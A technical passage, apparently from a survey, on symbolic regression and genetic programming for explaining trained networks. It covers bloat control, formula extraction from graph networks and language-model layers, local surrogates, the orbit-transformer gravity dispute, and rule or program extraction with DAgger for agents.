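The simplest remedy is a maximum size or depth. One rule of thumb is to estimate the size of the smallest formula that could work and add 50 to 200 percent. For the controller, this gives a limit between 8 and 15 nodes, and a limit of 11 or more would still allow both the cubic and the formula with dead code. Limits can also distort the search, because many programs replace an offspring that exceeds the limit with a copy of its parent. Parents close to the limit produce such offspring most often, so the population fills with their copies. Giving oversized offspring a fitness of zero avoids this. Another option is to start with a low limit and raise it only when a larger candidate beats the best one so far. On four benchmark problems, such a limit on depth gave similar fitness with much smaller trees, while limits on the number of nodes worked less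 well.

A fixed penalty, the λ in the formula loss + λ · complexity, is equally simple but hard to set. For the controller formulas in this and the previous section, the choice of λ determines the winner:

| λ | Formula with the lowest penalized loss | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.0005 | 0.05x³ + x² + 0.85x | 11 |
| 0.0005 to 0.0027 | x·(1.055x + 0.927) | 7 |
| 0.0027 to 0.75 | x·x + x | 5 |
| 0.75 to 1.6 | x·x | 3 |
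| above 1.6 | x | 1 |

If λ is too high, the search converges early on tiny formulas that explain very little. The right range depends on the scale of the outputs. Recording them in units ten times smaller would make every squared error 100 times larger, so the same λ would have far less influence.

Lexicographic parsimony pressure uses size only to break ties, so it doesn't require choosing a λ. It would rank x·x + x above the version with dead code, because their losses are identical. Ties are common when fitness is a count, such as the number of food pellets the ant finds, but rare when the loss is a decimal number and each formula has its own fitted constants. In symbolic regression, a much longer formula will therefore usually be selected over a shorter one even if it fits only slightly better.

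Two-objective selection keeps the candidates on the Pareto front of accuracy and size, so it needs no preset weight for trading one against the other. However, the formula x always stays on the front, because no formula is smaller and no other one-node formula fits the controller as well. Unless the search limits how many small, inaccurate formulas it keeps, they can fill much of the population.

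A double tournament first selects several candidates by fitness and then picks among these by size. The review of selection methods in *LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that double tournaments performed better than alternatives on symbolic regression and Boolean benchmarks. The Tarpeian method, which Poli proposed in 2003, gives a fitness of zero to randomly chosen candidates of above-average size without evaluating them. This saves time but may discard the best formula in the population.

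### Simplification and description length

Simplification does not reduce accuracy, because the formula's outputs stay the same. Ordinary simplifiers apply one rule after another and can get stuck. For example, (x + 1)·(x + 1) − 1 − x has 11 nodes and equals x² + x. Multiplying out the brackets lengthens it to 13 nodes before the terms cancel, so a simplifier that accepts only shorter forms will never expand them. An equality graph stores many equivalent forms at once and shares their common parts. The program adds the expanded form without discarding the original, keeps applying rules, and finally extracts the smallest form, which here has five nodes. Fabrício Olivetti de França and Gabriel Kronberger applied the technique to symbolic regression in 2023 to remove redundant constants. The number of equivalent forms can grow very quickly, so the program needs a limit on time or memory.

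Simplifying during the search can also remove useful material, such as the inactive nodes that make neutral mutation possible in Cartesian genetic programming. Simplifying only the final formulas avoids this, but the search then has to evaluate larger candidates throughout the run.

*Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (Morales and Sheppard, 2025) restricts growth by building the formula in stages. Its method explains a trained model by varying one input at a time while holding the others fixed. A transformer describes each input's effect with candidate "skeletons," which are formulas with placeholders for the constants. The method discards some equivalent skeletons, such as a sine that matches a shifted cosine, and then uses genetic programming to merge the rest while preserving their structure. In the paper's tests, it consistently recovered the structure of the original equations,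 while the two genetic programming methods used for comparison did not. However, a merge that preserves the skeletons will also preserve any mistake in them.

Minimum description length selects the formula that minimizes the total number of bits needed to write down the formula and record its errors. With four kinds of symbol, each node takes two bits in a simple encoding. If the errors follow a normal distribution, reducing the loss from L₁ to L₂ on N points saves (N/2) · log₂(L₁/L₂) bits. Going from x·x to x·x + x adds 4 bits and saves 15.3 on the controller's four points, so the longer formula has the smaller total. Moving from there to the nine-node formula with a loss of 0.006 adds at least 8 bits and saves only 0.6.

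With 1,000 points and the same losses, however, the nine-node formula would save 161 bits and be clearly preferred. This makes sense for measurements of nature, where more data can show that a small effect is real. When the target is a network, the researcher can choose to collect almost any number of points. With enough points, minimum description length will favor a formula that reproduces every small irregularity of the network, however long that formula is. The criterion therefore can't be used to determine how much detail a human reader needs.

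### What a node count misses

All these remedies depend on how the researcher measures size, and a formula with few nodes can still be hard to read. The expression cos(cos(2.19m)), similar to one that Vafa and colleagues obtained from a model of planetary motion, has five nodes, as many as x·x + x. Most people who remember some algebra can sketch x² + x, but few could say how the nested cosines change with m. The correction term that Tan and colleagues found in a language model's multiplication is also hard to interpret, although it has only eight nodes.

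Some measures penalize nesting more heavily. One adds up the sizes of all subtrees, so a node deep in the tree counts many times. Michael Kommenda and colleagues proposed another in 2015. It gives a constant a value of 1 and a variable a value of 2. A sum adds the values of its parts, a product multiplies them and adds 1, and a function such as cosine or the exponential raises 2 to the power of the value inside it. For cos(cos(2.19m)), the product has a value of 3, the inner cosine 2³ = 8 and the outer cosine 2⁸ = 256.

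For programs, researchers can use Halstead effort, which Maurice Halstead introduced in 1977 to estimate the mental work of writing or understanding code. It depends on the number of different operators (η₁) and operands (η₂), and on how often operators (N₁) and operands (N₂) occur in total:

effort = (η₁/2) · (N₂/η₂) · (N₁ + N₂) · log₂(η₁ + η₂)

The formula x·x + x has two different operators, each used once, and one operand used three times. Its effort is 1 · 3 · 5 · log₂ 3, or about 24. Adding the dead code (x − x)·x raises the effort to 198, while the number of nodes rises only from 5 to 11.

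| Measure | x·x + x | cos(cos(2.19m)) |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of branch sizes | 11 | 14 |
| Kommenda's measure | 7 | 256 |
| Halstead effort | 24 | 10 |

Halstead effort ranks the nested cosines as the easier expression because it ignores nesting and penalizes the repeated use of x. It is better suited to comparing programs, where a reader has to keep track of many variables and operations. Even for programs, it does not measure whether the variables have helpful names or stand for anything a person would recognize.

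### Growth in programs written by language models

Programs can also grow when a language model writes the variations. In *Code Evolution Graphs*, van Stein and Kotthoff (2025) found that language models tend to write more complex code when prompted repeatedly, and that this added complexity sometimes makes the program perform worse. The theories of bloat do not directly apply here, because they assume random changes and a language model's edits are far from random. Zhang and colleagues describe a tendency in the models themselves to write overly long or intricate code.

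Zhang and colleagues observed this growth when they used GPT-4.1 Mini to write selection operators, the part of a symbolic regression program that picks the parents. Without control, the code became longer over the generations and accumulated logic that was redundant or did nothing. The researchers set a limit of 30 lines in the prompt, not counting blank lines and comments. Language models do not always follow such a limit, so the researchers also considered length when choosing which operators survive. An operator loses points for every rival that scores at least as well and is the same length or shorter, and it loses more if the two are similar. A long operator with an unusual approach can therefore survive for a while, which reduces the risk that the search converges too early.

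How much evolved programs grow depends on the task. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 121 runs of four systems in which language models improve programs. None of the tasks involved explaining a trained system. In 59 runs on mathematical problems, the final best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and contained 1.70 times as many numerical constants. In 62 runs on programming contest problems, which started from large programs, neither length nor the number of constants changed much. Even so, separate tests showed that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of the contest problems on which they were checked.

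Scores on the mathematical problems improved as the programs grew, so the growth is not necessarily bloat. But when Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and tuned only their constants, using 24 evaluations for each, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the end of the run in 13 of 15 cases. Much of the code added later was therefore probably unnecessary for the final score. The systems also often undid their own edits. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

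## Equations extracted from neural networks

A formula can describe a whole network, one of its components, or the network's behavior near a single input. This choice affects how hard the search is and how much of the network the formula explains.

### Whole network, component or neighborhood

To fit a whole network, a researcher needs only its inputs and outputs. Tan and colleagues trained a small network to predict the temperature at position x and time t along a cooling rod. The network saw only ten temperature readings, but its training also penalized predictions that violated the heat equation. The researchers then sampled the trained network at 5,000 points, and PySR found the formula

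sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t)

The exact solution is sin(πx) · e^(−1.974t), so both constants are within half a percent of the true values. This network had only two inputs. With hundreds of inputs, a search over the whole network becomes impractical, because it has to get every part of the formula right at once.

Fitting one component at a time makes the search much smaller. If a network applies a function g to each part of its input and a function f to the sum of the results, with N candidates for each function, fitting them separately means searching about 2N candidates instead of N². *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a series of 100 time steps with five measurements each. If f and g each have a billion candidates, the separate searches cover 2 × 10⁹ candidates, compared with 10¹⁸ for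 a joint search.

Even a network that divides the work in this way may not learn exactly f and g. For example, it could compute 3g instead of g, and the next component could divide the sum by three. A formula for one component describes whichever version the network learned.

Researchers can also fit a formula to a network's behavior in a small region around one input. The network may behave simply there even if it is complicated elsewhere, but the formula doesn't describe its behavior outside that region.

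### Force laws in graph networks

A graph network for particles contains two smaller networks. One takes a pair of particles and computes a message, a list of numbers. The other takes a particle and the sum of the messages sent to it, and predicts the particle's acceleration. This structure matches the physics, where the total force on a particle is the sum of the forces from the others.

The training data for these networks contain accelerations but no forces between pairs. There is still a reason to expect the messages to represent forces. Leave mass aside, so that acceleration equals force, and let φ be the function that turns the summed messages into a prediction. For a particle with one neighbor, φ(e₁) = F₁, where e₁ is the message and F₁ the force. With two neighbors the forces add, so

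φ(e₁ + e₂) = F₁ + F₂ = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂)

A continuous function with this property is linear. If a message has as many components as the force, φ is normally invertible, so every message is a fixed linear transformation of the force. But with 100 components, the network can spread the force across them in many ways, so no single component has to resemble the force.

Cranmer and colleagues' results agree with this argument. They took the message components that varied most and tested how well the true forces explained them. R² never exceeded 0.036 in networks with 100 unrestricted components, but it was at least 0.947 in networks with only two or three, one for each dimension of the simulated space. Penalizing large messages also worked for springs and gravity-like forces but failed for electric charges, where R² stayed below 0.005.

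Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment in two dimensions with four force laws. For each network, they searched for a formula for each of two message components, for a total of eight formulas per training method.

| Message design | Formulas with the correct form (of 8) | Test error, electric charges | Test error, 1/r² force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 components, unrestricted | 4 | 18.2 | 24.1 |
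| 100 components, penalty on large values | 6 | 18.1 | 21.7 |
| 100 components, pulled toward a normal distribution | 4 | 39.8 | 57.8 |
| 2 components | 8 | 19.1 | 25.3 |
| 100 components, reduced to 2 during training | 8 | 19.4 | 23.8 |

The unrestricted networks predicted accelerations about as well as the two-component ones, but only half of their formulas had the correct form. Accurate predictions therefore do not guarantee that a short formula can describe what a component computes. The last design is useful because it finds the right number of components from the data, although the researcher still has to specify when it should stop.

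One of the formulas for springs was

message = (1/r − 0.9995) · (1.856Δx + 0.886Δy) + 0.032

where r is the distance between the particles and Δx and Δy are its horizontal and vertical parts. For a spring with a natural length of 1, the two parts of the force are proportional to (1/r − 1)Δx and (1/r − 1)Δy. The message is a mixture of the two, as the argument about linearity predicts.

For the 1/r and 1/r² forces, the formulas left out the receiving particle's mass. Tan and colleagues explain that the network can compute accelerations instead of forces in its messages, and dividing the force by the receiving particle's mass removes that mass from the formula. The formula without the mass describes the network's message component more accurately than Newton's law of gravitation would.

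The researchers also made the search easier by supplying r, Δx and Δy as inputs instead of the particles' raw coordinates. Someone studying an unfamiliar system might not know which combinations of inputs to supply. Tan and colleagues' work on the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaos with three variables, shows how much the choice of variables can matter. They mixed the three variables at random into ten measurements and trained a network to find its own three coordinates. PySR's formula for the first of these was

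(−0.14x₂ + 11.59)(x₂ − x₀) + (0.82x₁ + 4.16)(0.50x₂ + 0.61x₀ + x₁ + 7.09) − 34.48

The three extracted formulas were accurate, with a mean squared error of 15.7 on test data whose variance was 8,631. Although the first Lorenz equation is only 10(y − x), the formulas are hard to read because each of the network's coordinates mixes the original variables.

Cranmer and colleagues also tried their method on a problem where nobody knew the correct formula. They trained a graph network to predict the density of dark matter clumps from the properties of their neighbors, and extracted a new formula from it. The formula generalized better than the network to data unlike the training data. This makes it more useful to astronomers, but a less accurate guide to what the network does on those data, because the two disagree there.

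### One formula for each layer

Most networks do not have components with such clear roles. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, developed a method called SRNet that evolves a formula for every layer of an ordinary network. It describes the output hᵢ of layer i as

hᵢ = wᵢ · fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + bᵢ

Here fᵢ is an evolved formula that returns a single number, and wᵢ and bᵢ contain one constant for each neuron. SRNet encodes the formulas with Cartesian genetic programming and evolves all the layers together. It scores a candidate by its errors on the hidden layers and on the final output.

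This format assumes every neuron in a layer is a scaled and shifted copy of the same function, so it cannot describe a layer whose neurons respond to different things. The assumption may be a reasonable approximation for the networks with three to five neurons per layer that Luo and colleagues used for regression.

Combining the formulas for the layers gives one for the whole network, which can be very long. A network trained on sin x + sin(x + x²) produced

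0.29 − 4.01 sin(sin(2.36 cos(0.41 sin(0.26x + sin(sin x) − 0.068) + 0.49) − 2.03))

The error was only about 0.0006, but few readers could work out from this formula how the output changes with x. For another network, with three hidden layers, Luo and colleagues moved the formula to an appendix because it was too long.

A short formula can also be misleading. For a network trained on 2 sin x cos y, SRNet found 1.69 sin x − 0.01y + 0.002, which hardly depends on y. The average of 2 cos y over the training range is 1.68, so the formula in effect replaces cos y with its average. Changing the network's input y while holding x fixed would show whether the network's output also hardly depends on y or the search missed the effect of y.

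Luo and colleagues see it as an advantage that SRNet's formulas tend toward the function behind the training data, and suggest comparing the formula with the network to find the network's errors. This can work only if the formula is closer to that function than the network is. The tendency also conflicts with the goal of explaining the network, because a surrogate should reproduce the network's errors.

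The method also had trouble when the network had many input features. On a mushroom dataset with 22 features, SRNet's formula used four of them and reached 75.6 percent accuracy. LIME and MAPLE, which fit simple models to small regions, reached 93.8 and 98.2 percent. Luo and colleagues attribute the failure to having sampled 1,000 points near the network's decision boundary, too few to cover 22 dimensions.

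### Replacing layers of a language model

Layers in language models are much wider. Tan and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer that process each position in the text separately. Each MLP takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536. Symbolic regression can't handle nearly that many variables, so the researchers kept only the principal components, the directions in which the recorded values vary most, using 32 for the input and 8 for the output. For each layer, they then used PySR to search for eight formulas with up to 32 variables each.

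The researchers inserted the formulas into the model and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next word or word fragment, so lower is better. The original model scored 10.79. The table shows the increase in perplexity when formulas replace the MLPs, when the original MLPs stay but their inputs and outputs are compressed to the same principal components, and when the MLPs are removed.

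| MLPs changed | Formulas | Compression only | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 |
| 5 | 3.415 | 4.274 | 4.555 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

Tan and colleagues say the formulas harm the model's performance almost exactly as much as compression does at most settings, but their full results are more mixed. When up to three layers were changed, the two methods differed by about 3 percent or less. From four layers on, the formulas did clearly better, and their advantage grew as more layers were changed. When the researchers changed each of the 28 layers on its own, however, the formulas did better than compression in 14 and worse in the rest. In the second layer they failed completely, raising perplexity by 1,982, compared with 4.8 for compression.

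PySR fitted the formulas to approximate the compressed layers, so it is odd that they ever do much better. Where they clearly outperform those layers, they cannot be approximating them closely. They may do better because the original MLPs produce poor outputs when other altered layers distort their inputs, while simple formulas vary more smoothly. Compression is also a weak baseline, since with seven or more layers it was worse than removing the MLPs altogether.

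Removing a layer is a better baseline for judging how much of its work the formulas capture. Removing one MLP raised perplexity by 0.565 and replacing it with formulas raised it by 0.444, so the formulas restored only about a fifth of the layer's contribution. Most of the loss came from compression, so a better way to reduce the number of variables might improve the result considerably.

Even accurate formulas of this kind would be hard to interpret, because each variable is a weighted combination of 1,536 internal values and has no obvious meaning. The experiment was mainly about speed, and the gains were modest. Replacing one layer made the model 2.4 percent faster. With five layers replaced, it had the same perplexity as the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct but ran more slowly.

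### Formulas for a small region

SymTorch also includes SLIME, a method that Fong and Motani published in 2025. Like LIME, it explains a model's behavior around one chosen input, but it uses symbolic regression instead of a linear approximation. It collects the chosen input's nearest neighbors in the real data and adds artificial points scattered around it. It then looks for the formula s that minimizes

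Σ π(z) · (f(z) − s(z))² + M · Σ (f(z) − s(z))²

where f is the model. The first sum runs over the artificial points, with a weight π(z) that decreases with distance, and the second runs over the real neighbors. M determines how much the real data count.

Tan and colleagues compared SLIME and LIME on eight datasets, at five points in each. Two of the datasets had numerical targets, house prices and concrete strength. On these, SLIME had a higher R² than LIME at all ten points, but its R² was negative at four of them, meaning it did worse than a constant equal to the local average. LIME's R² was negative at nine. One of SLIME's formulas for house prices, −0.36x₂ + 1.43x₀/x₅, is easy to read but had an R² of −0.17.

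The other six datasets were classification problems. The researchers measured cross-entropy, which penalizes a surrogate for assigning low probability to the classes the model favors. SLIME did better at 24 of 30 points, LIME at four, and they tied at two. But SLIME can fail badly. At one point in the census data, its cross-entropy was 15.9, while LIME's was 1.2.

Some of LIME's disadvantage may come from the test's design. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings but evaluated both methods on points drawn the way SLIME draws its artificial points. If LIME fitted its line to a wider region, it would do poorly even if the line suited that region well.

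### Arithmetic in a small language model

Tan and colleagues studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on four tasks: adding and multiplying three-digit numbers, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and counting the ones in a string of six binary digits. The model often added explanations to its answers, so a program extracted the final number from each reply. The formulas therefore describe the model, the prompt and this program together, and an extraction mistake would look like an error in the model's arithmetic.

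For addition, PySR selected

x₀ + x₁ · [1.07 + 1/(x₀ − 70.16) − ε · (x₁ + 1/(sin x₁ + c))]

where ε is a very small constant and c is another constant. The published formula lacks the plus sign that joins x₀ to the rest, but without it the result would be close to the product of the two numbers. The correct sum, x₀ + x₁, was also on the Pareto front. PySR passed it over because the longer formula had a higher score.

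Tan and colleagues conclude that the model mostly adds correctly but makes some systematic errors. The model makes the same errors each time it gets the same questions, because the researchers had it always choose its most likely next token. But the formula describes a systematic pattern only if it also predicts errors on pairs of numbers that the search did not use.

The sine terms make this doubtful. Sine repeats every 6.28 units, so its values vary irregularly from one whole number to the next, in a pattern unrelated to decimal digits. The formula for multiplication has the extra term x₁ / (1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀). When x₀ is 222 or 224, this term is only about 0.04 times x₁ in size. When x₀ is 223, the denominator is almost zero and the term is more than 120 times x₁ in size, over half the correct product.

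The formula predicts an enormous error for 223 and almost none for its neighbors. The search may have used this term to fit a few very wrong answers, which strongly affect squared error. Asking the model to multiply 223 by several dozen numbers would test the prediction. The temperature formula has a similar term, which is about −59 at 51 degrees Celsius and 400 at 52.

The correct formula appeared on the Pareto front for every task except counting. The correct formula for counting is a sum of six variables with only 11 nodes, so a search would probably have found it if the model usually counted correctly. The selected formula is a long product that suggests no procedure for counting. Since there are only 64 possible strings, a table of the model's answers to all of them would describe its behavior more completely than any formula.

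### Planetary orbits and the law of gravitation

Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression to test whether a transformer that predicts orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. After further training it to predict forces, they searched for a formula in the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r. The correct law is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The five samples produced these formulas, each up to a constant factor:

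| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had constructed a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from the same retrained network, and each consisted of 1,000 predictions drawn at random from the same test set, so there is no reason to expect the network to behave differently from one sample to another. The formulas more likely differ because the search found no short formula that clearly fitted the predictions and returned a different poor one each time.

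Two of the formulas support this reading. One of the masses belongs to a planet, and the planets in these simulations had at most a thousandth of the sun's mass. The second formula is practically constant if m₁ is the planet's mass, and the fifth is practically constant if m₂ is. A constant formula means that the search found no useful relationship between the force and the masses or distance, not that the network follows a strange law of gravity.

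PySR found the correct law every time for the comparison model, or oracle, which estimated each force from the two most similar cases in its training data. The oracle had an easier task than the transformer because it received the masses directly. The transformer saw only positions, and a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass. To compensate, the researchers included two known forces from each test orbit in the training data, from which the transformer could in principle learn the missing factor.

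Another experiment makes it less likely that missing information about the masses explains the failure. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their motion reveals the ratio of their masses. Symbolic regression then gave m₁/eʳ, which increases with one of the masses and decreases with distance but is not Newton's law.

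Other evidence did not depend on symbolic regression. The researchers retrained the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that used these quantities should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. The transformer often did not, and it sometimes made similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

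Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in how the transformer represented positions. In Vafa and colleagues' version, each of the 7,000 bins per coordinate had its own list of initially random numbers, so the transformer had to learn from data which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the published model's lists with a linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to predict a known quantity, and obtained an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit became a blurred cloud, and a network cannot compute an inverse-square force accurately without accurate distances.

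More data would help, but slowly. In tests on simple sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate. Supplying continuous coordinates avoids the problem, but small errors then accumulate as the network predicts one position after another. Adding noise to the training inputs made the network robust to such errors, and with this change continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins.

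The remaining difference was how many past positions the network could use. A linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 from a network that could use two positions, and about 0.9 from one that could use 100. The pattern was reversed for the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.998 for the longer history and 0.9 for the shorter one. The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would not favor the Newtonian network.

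These results support Liu and colleagues' explanation, but their task was easier than the original one. All their orbits had the same central mass, so the network never had to infer a mass, and the force depended only on the planet's position. A probe also cannot show that the network uses the information it finds. For small time steps Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) · Δt²

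where r is now the planet's position and a its acceleration. Any network that predicts the next position accurately from the last two must produce something from which a weighted sum can recover the acceleration, and so the direction and strength of the force along each axis. The total strength of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so finding it with a linear probe is stronger evidence that the network computes a force.

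In a later study, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and trained transformers to report physical quantities as well as predict positions. Training on angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved long forecasts. But across their experiments, better estimates of physical quantities did not always lead to better forecasts, which is another reason not to assume that a network uses everything a probe can read from it.

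In this dispute, symbolic regression showed only that the original transformer's force predictions did not follow Newton's law closely enough for PySR to find it. It did not identify what the transformer computed instead or why it failed. Liu and colleagues relied on probes to diagnose and repair the transformer, and a researcher using probes has to know in advance which quantity to look for. They did not extract a formula from the repaired network, and they leave automatic extraction of laws to future work. A direct test would be to train the two-position network to predict forces and run the same search on its predictions. If the network has learned the Newtonian rule, PySR should return a force proportional to 1/r² in every sample.

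## Rules and programs that imitate trained agents

If-then rules and short programs often suit classifiers and agents better than formulas do, because the category a classifier assigns or the action an agent picks can change abruptly when an input crosses a threshold. Researchers evolved rules for classifiers first.

### Evolved rules for classifiers

Ulf Johansson, Rikard König and Lars Niklasson introduced G-REX (Genetic Rule Extraction) in 2003. It uses genetic programming to find rules that match a trained model's predictions, and it penalizes longer rules.

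*The Truth is in There* (Johansson, König and Niklasson, 2004) used advertising budgets to predict whether an unusually large share of people would mention a car brand in weekly interviews. G-REX evolved rules to match the joint prediction of eleven neural networks. One rule for Ford predicts an unusually large share if television spending is "rather high" and the brand's earlier result is "very high." These are fuzzy terms, which hold to a degree between 0 and 1. "Very" squares the degree, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, and the search evolves the threshold that the result must exceed.

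When the task was to predict how many people would name the brand first, the networks were right in 82 percent of test weeks on average, the evolved Boolean rules in 85 percent, and decision trees that a standard program built directly from the data in 62 percent. But similar accuracy does not imply high fidelity. For Hyundai, the networks were right in 37 of the 50 test weeks (74 percent) and the evolved rule in 47 (94 percent). The rule must have disagreed with the networks in at least ten weeks, so its fidelity was at most 80 percent.

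A trained model can also label inputs whose true category is unknown, which gives the search more examples. Johansson and Niklasson (2009), in *Evolving decision trees using oracle guides*, tried seven ways of combining such examples with the original data on 26 datasets. Trees evolved from the original data alone were the least accurate. Johansson, Sonstrod and Lofstrom (2011), in *One Tree to Explain Them All*, used a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to label the same inputs on which they would test the single trees meant to imitate it. The single trees matched the forest's accuracy on those inputs, and most were compact. Such a tree can help explain the forest's predictions on those inputs, but the result does not show that the two agree on other inputs.

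### Why small errors matter more for an agent

An agent's action affects which input comes next, unlike a classifier's prediction. A surrogate that acts slightly differently from its target agent can therefore reach states that the target never visits, and the recorded data contain no examples of what to do there.

Suppose a trained controller has to hold a device at position 0. The position x changes according to

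xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + aₜ

where a is the controller's action. Without any action, a deviation grows by 20 percent per step. The controller computes a = −0.7x, which halves the deviation instead. If all recorded runs start within 0.01 of zero, the recorded actions never exceed 0.007 in size, and the constant formula a = 0 fits them with a mean squared error below 0.00005. Even a small size penalty, such as 0.0001 per node, would make the search prefer this constant to the correct formula, which has three nodes. Yet a surrogate that does nothing lets a deviation of 0.01 grow to 14.7 in 40 steps.

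A simple bound shows how errors accumulate when the surrogate cannot recover. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and every step from the first mistake onward counts as bad. Over T steps, the expected number of bad steps is at most

ε · T(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, the bound is about 20 bad steps. A surrogate that recovered immediately from every mistake would average 0.2 bad steps. Doubling the run length roughly quadruples the bound.

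In some tasks, errors have little chance to compound. In Zernikov's tests on historical option prices, the hedges did not affect the market, and the only input that depended on earlier actions was the size of the current hedge. This probably helped the extracted formulas stay close to the networks.

### Asking the target about the surrogate's states

The usual remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced. It has four steps:

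1. Run the target and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a surrogate to all the records collected so far.
3. Run the surrogate, and query the target for the action it would take in each state the surrogate visits.
4. Add these states and actions to the records and return to step 2.

In the example, running the constant formula produces positions as large as 14.7, where the controller's action is −10.3. The constant now has a large error, so the next search would choose −0.7x.

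*Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) gives a guarantee for DAgger. After enough rounds, at least one of the surrogates satisfies

J(surrogate) ≤ J(target) + u · T · ε_N + O(1)

Here J is the expected total cost over T steps, and ε_N is the average error of the best available surrogate on the collected states. u bounds how much a single wrong action can add to later costs, and O(1) is a term that does not grow with T. The extra cost therefore grows in proportion to T rather than T². However, ε_N stays large if no formula in the permitted class fits the collected states. The guarantee also relies on finding a nearly optimal surrogate in each round, which an evolutionary search may fail to do.

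In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues compared DAgger with plain imitation while fitting about 40,000 policies, including linear formulas and decision trees. DAgger produced better policies on both classic control problems and simulated robots. Its policies almost always performed as well as the original network on the control problems, but on average they performed worse than the network on the robots.

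DAgger can improve the surrogate's control, but it adds states that the surrogate reaches by mistake and that the target may never reach on its own. This can be a drawback when the goal is explanation, because a formula that must also fit those states may become longer without describing the target's normal behavior any better.

### Imitating a controller or evolving a new one

Hein and colleagues compared imitation with a direct search for good controllers. Both methods used the same simulation, which they built by training networks to predict how the system responds to each action. The direct search tested each formula in the simulation, while the imitating search used it only to record the trained controller's actions.

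Besides the mountain car and the pole on a cart, they used the industrial benchmark, a simulated plant with random and delayed effects. Its controller adjusts three settings using the last 30 readings of six quantities. The table gives results in the learned simulation, where a lower penalty is better. The complexity measure counts a variable or a multiplication as 1, a division as 2 and an if-statement as 5.

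| Task | Inputs | Complexity of network | Penalty of network | Directly evolved formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 1,581 | 41.0 | Median penalty 41.8 at complexity 5 or more |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 2,471 | 27.1 | Median penalty 27.5 or less at complexity 13 or more |
| Industrial benchmark | 180 | 43,617 | 165.5 | Median worse than the network, but one run of ten slightly better |

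The ranking changed when Hein and colleagues tested the controllers on the real benchmark systems instead of the learned simulations. On the pole and the industrial benchmark, directly evolved formulas with a complexity of 11 or more outperformed the networks. The imitating formulas, which had already done worse on the pole, failed badly on the industrial benchmark, even though the imitating search used populations ten times as large.

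Hein and colleagues conclude that imitation is much less suitable for producing good controllers. But part of the gap may come from the data. All the states used for imitation came from the network's own runs, so the formulas had few examples of how to recover from their own mistakes. Adding DAgger to the imitating search would show how much of the gap was due to this lack of examples.

Another drawback of using the direct search for explanation is that the evolved formula can hide a flaw in the network. Hein and colleagues suggest that the networks did worse on the real systems because they had learned to exploit inaccuracies in the learned simulation. Short formulas are less able to do this, which makes them better controllers. But someone deciding whether to use the network needs to know about the flaw, so a formula that reproduced it would be a better explanation, even though it would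 be a worse controller.

On the pole task, ten independent runs of direct evolution produced formulas that used the same variables with similar ratios between their constants. This suggests that good simple controllers for the task have much in common. It does not show that the formulas explain the network, which may have found another solution.

Dutta, Wang and colleagues (2023) call the conflict between imitation and reward an "objective mismatch." Their method, *S-REINFORCE*, uses genetic programming to periodically fit formulas to a network during training. In some training episodes, the formula chooses the actions, and the method reweights the results to account for the difference between the formula's probabilities and the network's. Because the formula influences what the network learns, the method is a way to build a more interpretable agent rather than to explain an existing one.

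When a formula's outputs influence its later inputs, this feedback may also justify choosing a longer formula from the Pareto front for a small gain in accuracy. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) used PySR to replace learned training algorithms, rather than agents, with formulas. The most accurate formula consistently gave better training results than the one PySR selected by balancing accuracy and size.

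### Programs for an agent in a maze

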